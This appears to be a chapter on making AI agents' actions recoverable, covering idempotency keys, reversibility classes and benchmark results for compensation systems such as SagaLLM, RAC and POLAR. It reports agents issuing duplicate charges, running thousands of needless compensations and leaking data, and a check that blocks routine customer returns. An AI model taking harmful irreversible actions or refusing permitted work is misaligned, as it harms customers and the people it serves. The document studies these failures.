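To solve this, the program writes the email into a table called the outbox, in the same transaction as the invoice, so the database saves both or neither. A second program reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent. The outbox is also a convenient place to hold messages for ten minutes.

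But the second program can crash after it sends a message and before it marks it. When it restarts, it sends the message again. A duplicate email is only annoying, but a duplicate charge takes a customer's money. To prevent one, a program can attach an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended operation, to every attempt at that operation. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The table shows what happens to the $400 charge if the provider's first response gets lost:

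| | Without a key | With the key `invoice-7301-charge` |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The provider charges $400 | The provider charges $400 and saves the key with the result |
| Lost response | The agent can't tell whether the charge went through | The same |
| Second request | The provider charges another $400 | The provider finds the key and returns the saved result |
| Total charged | $800 | $400 |

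If one response in 500 gets lost and the company makes 10,000 charges a month, retrying without keys would charge about 20 customers twice. Never retrying would avoid this, but then the company would go unpaid whenever the request itself got lost.

A language model should not make up a new idempotency key for each attempt at a payment, because the provider would treat a new key as a new charge. The program can build the key from the invoice number and save it outside the agent's memory before the first request. Otherwise, an engineer who returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint may cause a second charge, since the agent no longer has a record of the first. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes research on this kind of failure, in which restoring an agent repeats an effect or revives a permission that should have lapsed.

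An idempotency key doesn't correct a mistake in the request. If the agent charges $4,000 instead of $400, each retry with that key returns the same $4,000 charge, and the refund needs its own key. Providers may also delete old keys, so the program should check whether a charge from last month already exists before retrying it.

### Four classes of reversibility

Several research groups have tried to classify an agent's actions in advance. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

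| Class | Definition | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact reverse exists, but another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup |

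"Read-only" would be a clearer name than "idempotent" here, because a charge with an idempotency key is safe to repeat but still takes the customer's money.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

Suppose the release agent has four read-only tools, three reversible ones, and three that charge cards, publish packages and send emails. The ratio of read-only and reversible tools to all tools is 0.7. Adding ten read-only tools would raise it to 0.85 without making a release any safer, because the ratio doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm it can do.

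The paper's formal results concern a user who changes the request while the agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions.

According to a second theorem, the agent should return to the point just before its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The proof assumes that going back further never costs less, and that read-only and reversible actions don't restrict what the agent can do next.

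Zhai and colleagues also claim that an agent taking *n* steps will on average take at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs, which would be 15 actions in 50 steps for the release agent. This would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but a real release might have 47 reads and edits and only three external effects.

### What happened when users changed their minds

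To test the return rule, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in event planning, travel and publishing. In one task, the agent has already proposed an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. An AI judge scored each result from 1 to 5. The main test used DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller one used Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Response to the change | Score, DeepSeek-V3 | Steps discarded, DeepSeek-V3 | Score, Haiku 4.5 |
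|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start (an ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Compensate for everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 2.48 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 2.07 |
| Add the change to the request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 2.08 |

With DeepSeek-V3, returning to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting and wasted far less work, but with Haiku it did no better than ignoring the user. Zhai and colleagues think the method needs an agent that can plan well after a compensation.

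The timing of the changes favored the method because each one arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, so there was normally only one action to offset. In a separate simulation without a real language model, some changes arrived after all such actions had taken place. The method's advantage over a restart was smaller in those cases, with an average of 2.10 steps discarded compared with 7.67. The tools were also simulated, so nobody could respond to the agent's actions by, for example, forwarding an email or spending $600.

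### Compensations written by a model

SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), applies sagas to AI agents and has a language model choose the compensations. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), the model writes a plan, a person checks it, and the model turns it into code with a compensation for each step. If a step fails, the code runs the compensations in reverse order.

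Perera and colleagues object that the model may invent a compensation or give it the wrong inputs. In the barcode release, it might choose the right refund tool but enter another customer's payment number. They also object that an unexpected failure sends SagaLLM back to planning, which is slow and can undo work that was fine.

Their own system, RAC, records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for every completed action, starting with the latest. Developers can pair an action with the one that compensates for it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight", in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. Without such a pair, RAC also asks a model, so it can make the same mistake as SagaLLM. Most of the published tests relied on a model for this step, so they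 provide little evidence about whether pairs written by people are safer.

On an existing set of customer-service tasks, both systems succeeded in at least 97% of cases. Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the number of successful runs:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
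|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights, the third of which always fails, and cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three runs are too few to give reliable success rates. Perera and colleagues also could not get the published SagaLLM code to work, so they tested their own repaired version. When they removed its limits, it ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on the second task before it stopped. If the compensations had been real refunds or emails, the recovery would have done far more damage than the original failure.

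RAC also struggled with the flight task, the clearest test of compensation. It recorded 15 compensations, although only two bookings needed cancelling. With the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC and the other systems failed the task in all three runs.

RAC's published algorithm also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. In the barcode release, if the registry rejected the request to withdraw the package, the algorithm would stop before issuing the refund.

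### Refusing actions without a known reversal

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would interfere with harmless actions that also can't be reversed, such as printing text. But if the company's agent had no tool for withdrawing packages, RAC would treat publishing one as having no side effects.

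POLAR, the reversibility check by Kang and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption and refuses any data-changing call that has no approved reversal in its human-written list. For an action that the agent can only compensate for, it calculates the score as follows:

score = confidence in the label × (1 − loss)

With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for a cancellation fee, the score is 0.855, above the minimum of 0.80. If the loss is 0.20, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR rejects the call.

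Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with no check, an AI critic and a simple list of compensations, using six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. They attempted 150 runs for each combination. For Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the average task score was 0.351 with no check, 0.393 with the critic, 0.440 with the list and 0.462 with POLAR. But on retail tasks, POLAR cut the score of gpt-oss-120B from 0.455 to 0.213. It often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers regularly ask for, because they affected an outside party. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the lower score.

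The graded scores may not explain the improvement on airline tasks. In one variation, the researchers let POLAR count only exact reversals. The airline list contained none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The experiment gives no evidence that grading works better than refusing almost every change.

Recovery is also a small part of the wider research on agents. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The count of 27 is approximate, because two people who labeled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. It also includes works on restoring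 an agent's memory or compensating for a half-finished task, so fewer than 27 address undoing outside effects.

### Who decides that an action is reversible

Researchers disagree even about simple cases. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, while Kang and colleagues give it a score of 0. Zhai and colleagues call a settled payment irreversible, but a shop that issues refunds every day would probably call it compensable. Whether a correction or a refund is good enough depends on the people affected.

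A tool's developer knows whether a reverse command exists, so it makes sense for the developer to supply the first label. The company using the tool should then confirm or change the label, because the company knows how a reversal would affect its customers. A language model can suggest labels, but a person should approve them. POLAR, for example, ignores labels drafted by a model until a person accepts them.

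An action labeled reversible can also become irreversible. A card charge is reversible until the payment is captured, and an email until it leaves the outbox. POLAR lets a person attach such a condition to a label and checks it before each call. A fixed label for each tool can't include these conditions, and it is the same for an email to one colleague as for an email to 40,000 customers.

Labeling an action as safer than it is can let an agent publish a password without review. Overstating the risk wastes reviewers' time. If the company labels every invoice edit irreversible and agents make 2,000 edits a month, approving them at one minute each takes about 33 hours and makes approval fatigue more likely.

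A correct but incomplete label may be the most dangerous kind. Kang and colleagues warn that their system can approve an action if the list gives a way to reverse it but omits an irreversible effect. For example, a company's billing software might automatically email every new invoice to the customer. If the listed reversal is "delete the invoice", an undo stack like STRATUS's would correctly remove the database row, but the customer would still have the email. A team can look for hidden effects like this by creating and deleting an invoice for a test customer, then checking that customer's inbox.
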